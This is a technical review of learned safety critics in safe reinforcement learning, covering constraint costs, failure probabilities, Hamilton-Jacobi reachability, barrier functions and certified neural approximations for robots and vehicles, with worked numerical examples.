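# Learned safety critics in safe reinforcement learning: approximating constraint costs from simulator data under partial observability

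## Constraint costs, risk functions and what a critic estimates

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much harm a situation or action will lead to, or how likely it is to end in failure. Engineers train safety critics for robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines, and use them to reject dangerous actions before the machine carries them out or to steer training away from dangerous behaviour. The training data usually come from a simulator, which tracks the exact position and speed of every object and can therefore mark each harmful step. The real machine has only its sensors, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference. A simpler difficulty is that researchers use the word "risk" for several different quantities.

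Safety critics are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. This is called a Markov decision process. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected sum of rewards. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, so that later rewards count for less. A critic is a network that estimates this future sum, and a safety critic is one that estimates the corresponding sum for harm.

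### Costs and budgets

Designers could try to express safety through the reward, with a penalty for each collision. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, argue against this. It is hard to balance the task and its safety within one number, they write, and a reward stretched to cover complicated safety requirements can produce side effects later. The usual alternative is a constraint cost, a number, often 0 or 1, that marks a step as harmful and stays separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds this cost $c$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary problem:

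$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The sum on the right is the cost return. Some authors discount it and some do not.

Enforcing a cost budget can reduce reward as well as cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 16 algorithms on simulated robots in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used test suite, with a budget of 25. On a task where a small wheeled robot drives to a series of goals, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost reached a reward of 32.57 and a cost return of 58.91. A version with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the cost exceeds the budget, reduced the cost return to 9.84 and the reward to 14.57. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) still used this suite and budget in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*.

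If each harmful step has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 permits an average of 25 harmful steps per episode, so a policy can cause harm in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) object to budgets because a limit on the expected cost still lets the agent violate safety at particular states. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven formulations, the strictest of which requires every step to stay within its limit with probability 1. They add that stricter formulations usually lower the reward.

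Hogewind and colleagues set their budget on the undiscounted sum of costs but train their critic to predict the discounted sum, so the critic's output is not directly comparable to the budget. For example, a steady cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to 25 without discounting and to about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

### When the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which the environment draws with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t)$, instead of the hidden state $s_t$. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the constrained version. Reward and cost remain functions of the true state and the action, and the budget works as before, but the policy must now choose each action based on the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$.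 The best policy may need all of that history, which grows without limit.

In practice the agent keeps a window of the last $l$ steps. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that this changes the expected discounted cost return by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly old information stops mattering. With $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a window of ten steps, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If old observations matter for a long time, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

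A simulator avoids this problem because it computes the cost from the full state. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, the cost is 1 whenever the robot's true coordinate satisfies $|x|>x_{\text{lim}}$. The body sensors of the simplest robot in the suite supply twelve numbers (acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field, each along three axes), none of which is a position. Other tasks charge a cost for touching a pillar, entering a hazard zone or displacing a vase. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes a similar setup in which the robot receives 64 lidar readings for each type of obstacle, plus its own motion, while actual contact triggers the safety signal. The sensors can also miss what the cost depends on. Ji and colleagues found that one lidar mode in Safety Gym, the suite's predecessor, could not detect low-lying objects.

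A cost label is the constraint cost that a simulator attaches to a recorded step. Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that most methods assume these labels are available, though in many real settings nobody can write down the cost function. Methods also differ in whether the agent can observe the cost while it acts. Li and colleagues include the current constraint value in the history, so their agent can always tell whether it is currently safe. A robot without a contact sensor does not have even this information.

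### Four quantities called risk

The immediate cost is the simplest of the four:

$$c_t = c(s_t,a_t).$$

The immediate cost depends only on the present step, so it presupposes no policy. It also does not reflect imminent danger, so a car moving at full speed one metre from a wall has an immediate cost of 0. Ji and colleagues also criticise the 0-or-1 cost that Safety Gym used by default, because a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying.

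The discounted cost return looks ahead:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k c_{t+k}\,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

The critic's estimate is for the case where the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. Repeated harm adds up, so the estimate can exceed 1.

The probability of failure ignores repetition. With $U$ for the set of failure states,

$$F^\pi(s)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_{t+k}\in U \text{ for some } k\ge 0 \,\big|\, s_t=s\big).$$

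This probability also depends on the policy. Li and colleagues distinguish it from the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve, written here as $F^*(s)=\inf_\pi F^\pi(s)$. For example, a careless driver can have a high $F^\pi$ in a state where $F^*$ is 0.

The worst safety margin over time uses a signed quantity $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the radius of the robot, which is negative when the robot violates the constraint:

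$$M(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{k\ge 0}\, h(s_{t+k}).$$

It assumes a policy that only avoids harm. The sign of $M$ indicates safe or unsafe, and control theorists compute $M$ from a recursive condition known as the reachability equation. If disturbances such as wind act on the system, the standard version assumes the worst sequence of them from a bounded set. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, find this too pessimistic for disturbances that are random rather than adversarial. The method also fails for unbounded disturbances such as Gaussian noise.

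Wachi and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. A budget of 0.01 on the undiscounted count therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 1%. A budget of 25 does not limit the failure probability, because no probability exceeds 1. The expected count can also be much larger than the failure probability. A policy that spends one step in a hazard zone in every episode and a policy that spends 100 steps there in one episode out of 100 both have an expected cost of 1, but their failure probabilities are 1 and 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a suitable cost constraint can imply a limit on the failure probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

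The cost return and the probability of failure coincide in one common case, where entering a failure state costs 1, every other step costs 0 and the episode ends at failure. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the cost return in this case as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) notes that with a discount of 1 it is exactly the probability of failure.

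Discounting substantially changes what the critic estimates. Simsir and colleagues show that the discounted quantity equals the expected value of $\gamma^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the first harmful one and the term is 0 if no harm occurs. A small value can therefore mean that harm is either unlikely or distant. With $\gamma=0.9$, a certain crash 22 steps away scores 0.098, slightly less than a 10% chance of a crash right now. Li and colleagues show that if the episode stops at random after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the discounted value is the exact probability that harm occurs before the stop. At $\gamma=0.9$, the critic looks ahead nine steps on average.

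One reason to discount, given by Fontanari and colleagues, is that a machine that runs indefinitely with a small risk at every step will almost surely fail eventually. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of failure within 1,000 steps is 63%. The undiscounted probability of failure is therefore close to 1 in nearly every state and is little use for telling safer states from riskier ones. Instead of discounting, Fontanari and colleagues give the task an end point and estimate the probability that the machine reaches its target before it fails.

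### A worked example

A car moves from state C to state N. At N it crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends the trip safely. The crash has a constraint cost of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Quantity | Policy it presupposes | At C | At N | At the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted cost return | drive on | 0.162 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Probability of failure | drive on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
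| Worst-case verdict, no brakes | drive on, the only option | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Worst-case verdict, brakes that work at C only | the best avoiding policy | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

Working backwards from the crash, which has value 1, gives N, one step earlier, a discounted value of $0.9\times 0.2\times 1=0.18$. C is one step before N, so its value is $0.9\times 0.18=0.162$. The failure probability is 0.2 at both N and C, since nothing can go wrong between them. The worst-case verdict depends on whether the car may brake, not on the 0.2. If the brakes work at C, the lowest achievable failure probability there is 0, but it is still 0.2 for a driver who never brakes.

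These differences matter when a critic is used to control actions. A safety filter, for example, replaces an action when the critic rates it too risky. Suppose the last place where the car can stop is ten steps before N. The failure probability there is still 0.2, but the discounted value is only 0.063, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would let the car pass and would intervene only when braking no longer helps. This happens even though the critic estimates the discounted value perfectly, because the decision should depend on the failure probability.

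### Fitting a critic to data

Training adjusts the weights of the network so that its output $f$ comes close to a set of target numbers $y$. Two measures of closeness are common:

$$\text{squared error: } (f-y)^2, \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } -y\log f-(1-y)\log(1-f).$$

Suppose the data contain many visits to N, with $y=1$ for the 20% in which the car crashed and $y=0$ for the rest. If the network predicts $f$, the average squared error is $0.2(1-f)^2+0.8f^2$, which is smallest at $f=0.2$, as is the average cross-entropy. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing either loss gives the mean of the targets, which for a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1. If the network receives an observation instead of the state, the mean is taken over all the states that produce that observation, so the network gives them all the same estimate.

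Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the critic predicts a crash probability of 0.01 and the car crashes, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. If it predicts 0.0001, the squared error rises only to just under 1, while the cross-entropy doubles to 9.2. This favours cross-entropy where failures are rare and a confident "safe" prediction is the more serious error. However, cross-entropy requires targets between 0 and 1, so it does not suit a cost return that counts repeated violations.

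The choice of targets probably matters more than the choice of loss. One option is to run the simulator to completion many times from the same state and use the share of runs that end in failure as that state's risk label. A thousand runs from N would give 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.013. The label contains no error from the network, but it takes many runs to compute and describes only the policy used in them. Rare failures require even more runs, because at a true risk of 1 in 10,000, about nine in ten batches of a thousand runs contain no failure. Low and Kumar also fit the outcomes of whole runs, but with only one safe-or-unsafe label per recorded trajectory. They write the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product of one score per step and fit the product with cross-entropy. The individual scores then indicate which steps made the trajectory unsafe.

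The other option is bootstrapping, which means training an estimate towards the observed cost plus the network's own estimate for the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the target

$$y = c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\, f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where the policy under evaluation supplies the next action. In the car example, let the estimates for C and N both start at 0 and the estimate for the crash at its true value of 1. In the first pass over the data, a fifth of the transitions out of N lead to the crash and have the target 0.9, and the rest have the target 0, so the estimate for N moves to 0.18. The target for C is still 0 in that pass, because it relies on the old estimate for N. In the second pass it becomes $0.9\times 0.18=0.162$. Knowledge of the crash travels backwards one step at a time.

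This method needs only single transitions, which can come from unfinished episodes and from older policies. Fontanari and colleagues stress that the bootstrapped estimate also covers an unlimited future, even though they cut off each simulated run after a fixed time. However, an error in the estimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it. If the network's estimate for N is 0.10 when the true value is 0.18, its estimate for C settles at 0.09, however many transitions from C to N the data contain. The training targets would also shift with every update if the network computed them itself, so Fontanari and colleagues compute them with a second copy, which they move toward the first by about a thousandth of the difference at each step.

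Without a discount, bootstrapping can also fail to determine a unique estimate. If a car circles a roundabout forever without crashing or arriving, bootstrapping requires only that each estimate equal the next, so any constant works. Fontanari and colleagues must therefore assume that every run eventually ends. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 removes the problem because each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This is the second reason for discounting, and it is why Li and colleagues use a discount.

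Small changes in the training target change what the critic estimates. Hogewind and colleagues use $c_t+\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, without the factor $(1-c_t)$ that Thananjeyan and colleagues apply to the second term. Their critic therefore estimates the discounted sum of all future costs, while the critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues counts only the first violation. For a robot stuck in a hazard zone at a cost of 1 per step, with $\gamma=0.9$, the estimates are 10 and 1 respectively. Both papers use squared error and call the network a safety critic. Simsir and colleagues also count only the first violation, but they fit the bootstrapped target with cross-entropy, which is possible because the target always lies between 0 and 1.

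Researchers hold four views on how best to obtain such an estimate. One group starts from the equations of motion, computes an analytic risk function (a measure such as $M$ that a formula defines over the true state), and then certifies a bound on the error of a faster approximation. A second group relies on the simulator, labels many of its states and fits a network directly to the labels. A third, larger group lets the agent act, records the costs and bootstraps from them, without a model of how one state leads to the next. A fourth group holds that the agent should first learn a latent dynamics model, a network that compresses past observations and actions into a vector and predicts how that vector will change, and should then use this model to estimate the risk.

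## Computing an analytic risk function and certifying its approximation

Engineers who start from the equations of motion can say exactly what their risk estimate means. The worst safety margin $M$ depends on how the machine moves, how hard it can brake or steer, and where the obstacles are, but not on which policy collected the data. $M$ also satisfies an equation at every state, so engineers can substitute an approximation into the equation and measure the misfit without knowing the true $M$. If the misfit is small everywhere, so is the approximation's error. With recorded transitions alone, engineers can test a critic only at the recorded states.

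### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The standard way to compute $M$ is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from the signed margin $h(s)$ and looks one step further ahead in each round:

$$M_0(s)=h(s),\qquad M_{k+1}(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a\min_d M_k(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $d$. $M_k$ is the best worst-case margin that the machine can guarantee over the next $k$ steps. In many systems, it stops changing after enough iterations.

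Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step, and braking can reduce its speed by 1 each step. The present margin is 2, so $M_0=2$. If the car brakes at once, it travels 2 metres in the first step and reaches the wall, so $M_1=0$. In the second step it would travel another metre, so $M_2=-1$. It then stops, so the value stays at $-1$. The car was therefore already in the unsafe set, the set of states with $M<0$, when it was 2 metres from the wall.

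In continuous time, let the state change at the rate $\dot s=g(s,a,d)$ and let $\tau$ be the time remaining. The recursion becomes a differential equation:

$$\min\Big\{-\partial_\tau M+\max_a\min_d \nabla M\cdot g(s,a,d),\;\; h(s)-M\Big\}=0,\qquad M(0,s)=h(s).$$

Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the second term is zero, the present margin is the worst the machine will have. If the first is zero, $M$ changes with the time remaining at the rate that the best action and the worst disturbance produce.

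*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solution supplies both parts of a safety filter. The sign of $M$ shows when to intervene, and its gradient gives the action that steers the machine away from failure most strongly. The states with $M\ge 0$ also form the largest possible safe set, because no control can prevent failure from any other state. A filter based on $M$ therefore does not need to intervene until the last safe moment. But if the task controller keeps pushing the machine towards the boundary of this set, the filter switches on and off and the machine moves erratically.

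### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function usually certifies a smaller safe set but must meet a simpler condition. It is a smooth function $B$ that is non-negative only at states that satisfy the constraint. Wherever $B=0$, some available action must keep $B$ from falling. Wang and colleagues show that this condition on the boundary is enough to let the machine stay inside the set forever. Designers usually impose a stronger condition, $\dot B\ge-\alpha B$ with some $\alpha>0$, so that the machine slows its approach to the boundary.

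A car is at distance $x$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$. The distance left after an emergency stop, $B=x-v^2/(2b)$, is a barrier function because it stays constant under full braking. The distance $x$ is not, because a car that reaches the wall at speed has no action that keeps $x$ from falling. At 20 metres, 10 metres per second and a maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, $B$ is 10 metres. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, $B$ may fall by at most 5 metres per second, so the car must brake at at least half its maximum. A switching filter would not act until $B$ reached 0.

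A barrier-function filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so its corrections are smooth. However, the designer must first find the barrier function $B$. Wang and colleagues note that formulas exist for dynamics with special structure, but that control limits complicate the design. Neural barrier functions extend the method to larger systems but rely on a controller that the designer supplies.

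### Why exact computation does not scale

Solvers for the reachability equation store $M$ on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with four state variables has $10^8$ cells, which take up 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. A drone with twelve state variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate) has $10^{24}$ cells, which would take up four trillion terabytes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six dimensions, and papers from 2025 still give five or six. Some larger systems have dynamics that let engineers split them into parts and solve each part separately, but this takes extra design work.

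### Learning the value by trial and error

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by fitting a network to the recursion at the states the machine visits. Without a discount, however, the recursion has the same defect as the bootstrapped estimate for the car on the roundabout. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall it reduces to $M=\min\{5,M\}$, which every number up to 5 satisfies. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a discount. Without disturbances, their discounted safety Bellman equation is

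$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. Taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge an error, so each update shrinks the largest error by the factor $\gamma$, as in the update for the cost return. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that the undiscounted update lacks this property. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

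However, the discount can cause unsafe states to be classified as safe. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable crash and $-1$ from then on. At $k$ steps before the crash, the equation gives $V=1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is positive seven or more steps before the crash, so even an exact solution classifies those states as safe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same happens at 69 or more steps. The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, but each update then reduces the error by less.

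Other discounted formulas still classify states correctly as safe or unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes one that combines reachability with barrier functions. Ganai and colleagues explain a simpler one, which multiplies a violation $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. In the notation used here, the crash above scores $-\gamma^k$, which never becomes positive. However, every safe state scores exactly 0, regardless of its margin, and a small network error can make a distant crash indistinguishable from safety.

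Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *$\lambda$-Reachability*, instead look a random number of steps ahead in each update, about 100 on average in their main setting, and train towards the worst margin observed over that stretch. The longer the stretch, the less likely they are to add the network's estimate for its end. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin better than the one-step equation did. Their value is specific to one given walking policy, so it can be negative where a better policy would stay upright.

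None of these learned values has an error bound. The convergence proofs apply only to exact updates, but a neural network's updates are approximate. Wang and colleagues still recommend this approach for machines that engineers can run but cannot describe with equations.

### Bounding the error of a neural approximation

Engineers who have the equations of motion can train a network $\hat M$ directly on the differential equation. DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) samples random states and times and adjusts $\hat M$ until the residual, the network's error in satisfying the equation, is small at those points. The method needs no grid or labels.

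A low average residual is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested DeepReach on a simulated drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. Despite the simple dynamics, the network converged to a physically impossible solution that greatly overestimated the safe set. Researchers have since tried to bound the error over the whole domain, correct for it after training, and control its direction.

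Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain a formal bound. If the network misses the final condition by at most $\epsilon_1$ and the differential equation by at most $\epsilon_2$, at every state and time in the domain, then

$$|\hat M(\tau,s)-M(\tau,s)|\le \epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\tau .$$

A solver establishes the two limits by taking the network as a symbolic formula and searching for a state where the misfit exceeds them. If it finds one, the network is retrained near that state and the search is repeated. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds everywhere in the domain, not only at sampled points. Engineers can then shift the threshold by the size of the bound to get a set that is guaranteed to contain every unsafe state.

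The proof requires known dynamics that are bounded and do not change abruptly from one state to the next, and any disturbance must stay within fixed limits. It also takes a lot of computation. Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the method with a 16-neuron network on a point that moves along a line under controlled acceleration. The solver certified an error of 0.30 in 23 minutes. After retraining, the lowest error they certified was 0.243, which took 92 minutes to check, and they could not certify 0.219.

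They report no loss of volume, but the error is large for this problem. The function that defines their starting region rises from $-0.5$ at the centre to 0 at the edge, and shifting its threshold by 0.243 would enlarge the region by 49%. Adding layers and neurons makes the problem harder for the solver, so the method is far from handling the networks that Feng and colleagues train, which have three layers of 512 neurons each.

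Feng and colleagues accept a statistical guarantee instead, using conformal correction, which calibrates a threshold on simulated test cases. After training, they draw random states, simulate the learned safety controller from each, and find a margin $\delta$ large enough that almost no state with $\hat M>\delta$ leads to failure. In their experiments, at most 0.1% of the states in the corrected set are unsafe, and the chance that the calibration is wrong is at most $10^{-16}$. This is less demanding than it sounds, because about 37,000 random runs without a failure would justify the same statement for a set fixed in advance.

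The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the set, not to every state in it or to the states a machine actually visits. This matters for safety filters because a machine using one may spend much of its time near the boundary, where the unsafe 0.1% is probably concentrated. The calibration also relies on simulated runs without disturbances, so it does not cover wind or errors in the model.

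The amount of safe volume the correction removes depends on the network's accuracy. A single margin $\delta$ applies everywhere, so one badly learned region can empty the whole set. For the vertical drone, the correction left the plain DeepReach network with no verified safe set. Feng and colleagues then trained a network on the equation together with approximate values of $M$, obtained by simulating many control sequences from a state and keeping the best. The new network's verified set covered 24.62% of the state space, while the true safe set covers 26.22%, so the correction and the remaining network error together removed about 6% of the safe volume.

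For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the verified share rose from 71.26% with plain DeepReach to 93.69%. The true share is unknown but cannot exceed 96.91%, because the obstacle takes up the rest. A controller that imitated an expert crashed a simulated racing car in all 30 runs, but in none when a filter built on the learned value was added.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, address the direction of the error during training. Ordinary DeepReach penalises a positive and a negative residual equally. Let

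$$r=\partial_\tau\hat M-\max_a\min_d\nabla\hat M\cdot g(s,a,d).$$

If $r\le 0$ and $\hat M\le h$ everywhere, a standard theorem implies $\hat M\le M$ everywhere. The network may then classify safe states as unsafe, but never unsafe states as safe. ConDR's network satisfies $\hat M\le h$ by construction, because it subtracts a positive quantity from $h$. To achieve $r\le 0$, ConDR penalises every residual above $-\epsilon$ during training, so $r$ stays at or below zero if the training error is smaller than $\epsilon$. A network could meet both conditions by classifying every state as unsafe, and this happened in a test without an additional penalty to prevent it.

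Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe and lies at most $\epsilon\tau$ below the true value. In their aircraft problem, where two planes collide at a distance of 0.25, $\epsilon=0.02$ and the horizon is 1, so the gap is at most 0.02. The trained network only approximates this solution, so they use sampling to bound how much it violates the two inequalities. The bound holds on 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence. It does not formally certify the network, because the theorem needs the inequalities to hold everywhere and a trajectory can pass through the remaining 1%.

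The measured errors did shift to the cautious side. In the aircraft problem with three state variables, ConDR's value was at or below the true value at 96% of states, compared with 66% for DeepReach. ConDR classified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 0.0009, compared with 0.0022 for DeepReach. After each method's sampled correction, ConDR marked 9.7% of the state space as unsafe and DeepReach marked 11.6%, while the true share is 8.6%. The loss of safe volume was therefore about 1% for ConDR and 3% for DeepReach.

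ConDR also tolerates some error in the dynamics. When Givens and colleagues changed the speeds of the two planes without updating the filter, the collision rate stayed at its usual level until the relative change was about as large as $\epsilon$. Increasing $\epsilon$ raised this tolerance but made the safe set less accurate.

The evidence from higher dimensions is weaker. Givens and colleagues described the same two planes with six state variables instead of three and started the evading plane only from states that the exact solution marks as safe. Against a learned pursuer, it still collided in 7.8% of runs with ConDR and 9.8% with DeepReach. With three state variables, ConDR's rate was 0.4%. At equal rates of missed danger, the two methods' unsafe sets in six dimensions were also almost the same size, so the advantage in volume came partly from where each method sets its threshold. On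 the quadrotor, ConDR reduced collisions from 8.5% without a filter to 5.2%, though some of those runs may have started from states where no controller could have avoided the obstacle.

### When the state is not known exactly

All these guarantees assume that the robot's state is known, that the equations of motion are accurate and that $h$ describes every obstacle. A robot with a camera does not automatically meet any of these conditions. Even a mathematically sound certificate can fail to protect a robot whose position estimate is off by a metre. A new obstacle also changes $h$, and therefore $M$. Feng and colleagues trained their racing-car network for five hours on one track, and its value function does not apply to another.

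Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, answer the part of this objection that concerns the state. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. An attacker may change each pixel by a small amount. At every step, a verification tool computes the full range of estimates that such changes could produce, and the filter widens this range by the known error of the estimator. The result is a box $X$ that contains the true state. The filter accepts an action $a$ only if

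$$\min_{s\in X,\;d} M(s')\ge 0,$$

so the action must be safe for every state in the box. Otherwise it applies the action with the best worst case over the box.

In simulation, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that steered the unfiltered aircraft off it. Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. Rober and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays in the safe set, but the proof covers only a single control input and requires a known bound on the estimator's error. Near the boundary, one direction of steering must also be safe for all the states in question. The box must be small enough too, and the filter has to check this as it runs.

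This makes the method suitable for noisy or manipulated images of a known runway. It is much less suitable when the images lack information needed for safety. If an obstacle is hidden, a box that covers every possibility may leave no action that is safe for all of them. $M$ is still computed on a grid, here in three dimensions, and the runway edges are part of the model.

Other researchers apply the discounted equation directly to observations. Ganai and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which the critic receives camera images, and the humanoids of Chen and colleagues scan the terrain in front of them. Such critics can respond to obstacles that nobody entered into a model, but they lose the formal bound because two different states can produce the same image. Latent safety filters solve the same kind of equation over a learned latent state. Regression on labelled simulator states does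 not use the equation, so it is easier to apply to a complicated machine but leaves no residual from which to derive a bound.

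## Learning the risk directly from labelled simulator states

Engineers who have a simulator can estimate risk without writing down equations of motion. They can start the simulator from any state and compute a risk label, which is the share of runs that end in failure. The label reflects everything in the simulated world, including obstacles that the machine's sensors miss. A network then learns to predict the label from the observation alone, so the machine needs neither a map nor a simulator after training.

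Learning the risk from labelled simulator states is ordinary supervised regression. The targets stay fixed during training, so errors do not spread from state to state as they do with bootstrapping. Engineers choose which states to label, and can include dangerous ones that a competent policy would rarely reach. They can also measure the critic's error on a fresh set of labelled states. However, a small average error on sampled states does not guarantee a small error on any particular state.

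### Learned Risk Metric Maps

Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023), in *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, use two short algorithms. The first estimates the risk of a single state. If the machine is already in collision, the risk is 1. Otherwise the algorithm simulates 32 continuations of two seconds each, with controls drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range. From the end of each continuation that has not collided, it simulates 32 more. Write $z_{ij}=1$ if continuation $j$ from the end of branch $i$ collides and 0 if it does not. The label is then

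$$\hat\rho(s)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}q_i,\qquad q_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if branch } i \text{ collides,}\\[2pt] \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j} z_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, if 8 of the first 32 branches collide and half the continuations from each of the other 24 also collide, the label is $(8+24\times 0.5)/32=0.625$.

The second algorithm builds the training set by generating random obstacle layouts, sampling states in them, recording what the sensors would return at each state, and labelling the state with the first algorithm. Allen and colleagues then train a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to minimize squared error. For a simulated car, they labelled 35,072 states in 274 layouts, using up to 1,056 simulated continuations per state, or up to about 37 million in total. This work is done before deployment, and many processors can share it because the trees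 are independent of each other.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, using labelled states that they had kept out of training.

| System | State variables | Numbers observed | Mean absolute error, test | Mean squared error, training | Mean squared error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in mazes | 3 | 8 | 0.055 | 0.0037 | 0.034 |
| Car among round obstacles | 4 | 17 | 0.037 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 |
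| Quadrotor in rooms with obstacles | 12 | 16 | 0.011 | 0.00017 | 0.00050 |

The quadrotor result is the most interesting, because no grid solver for the reachability equation can handle twelve state variables. But an error of 0.011 would be easy to achieve if nearly all the sampled states had a risk close to 0 or 1, and Allen and colleagues do not report how the labels were spread. The errors are absolute, on a scale from 0 to 1, although they describe them as below 10% of the true risk. For a state with a risk of 0.02, an error of 0.037 is almost twice the risk.

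In the mazes, the squared error was nine times as high in testing as in training. The most likely explanation is that the test mazes contained arrangements of walls that were rare or absent in training. The network is very unlikely to have memorised the training states, because it has only about 640 adjustable weights for 65,536 states. Hidden state is also a less likely cause, because it would probably have raised the training error too.

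The maze errors are also very uneven. The mean squared error is 0.61 times the mean absolute error. If no error exceeded $x$, this ratio could be at most $x$, so the critic was wrong by more than 0.6 on some test states. Errors of that size are the ones that matter for a safety filter, and the average error of 0.055 doesn't reveal them.

### A race against the clock

Allen and colleagues tested whether the critic prevents accidents in a simulated car driven by a controller that steers to a goal and ignores obstacles. A "guardian" can override this controller. The guardian that uses the learned critic brakes and turns as hard as possible while the estimated risk exceeds 0.85, then returns control. The comparison covered 2,048 random scenes.

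| Guardian | Obstacles | Time per decision | Collision | Goal reached | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | 5 | 2.4 ms | 29.7% | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| Barrier functions | 5 | 52.9 ms | 35.1% | 46.2% | 18.8% |
| None | 5 | 1.0 ms | 55.4% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Constant braking | 5 | 0.3 ms | 9.0% | 0.6% | 90.4% |
| Reachability | 1 | 344 ms | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% |

In some scenes a collision is unavoidable from the start, and the 9.0% collision rate under constant braking is a rough estimate of their share. The remaining collisions, about 46 percentage points, were avoidable. The critic prevented 26 of those points and the barrier functions 20, even though the critic received twelve distance readings and the barrier-function guardian received the exact position of every obstacle.

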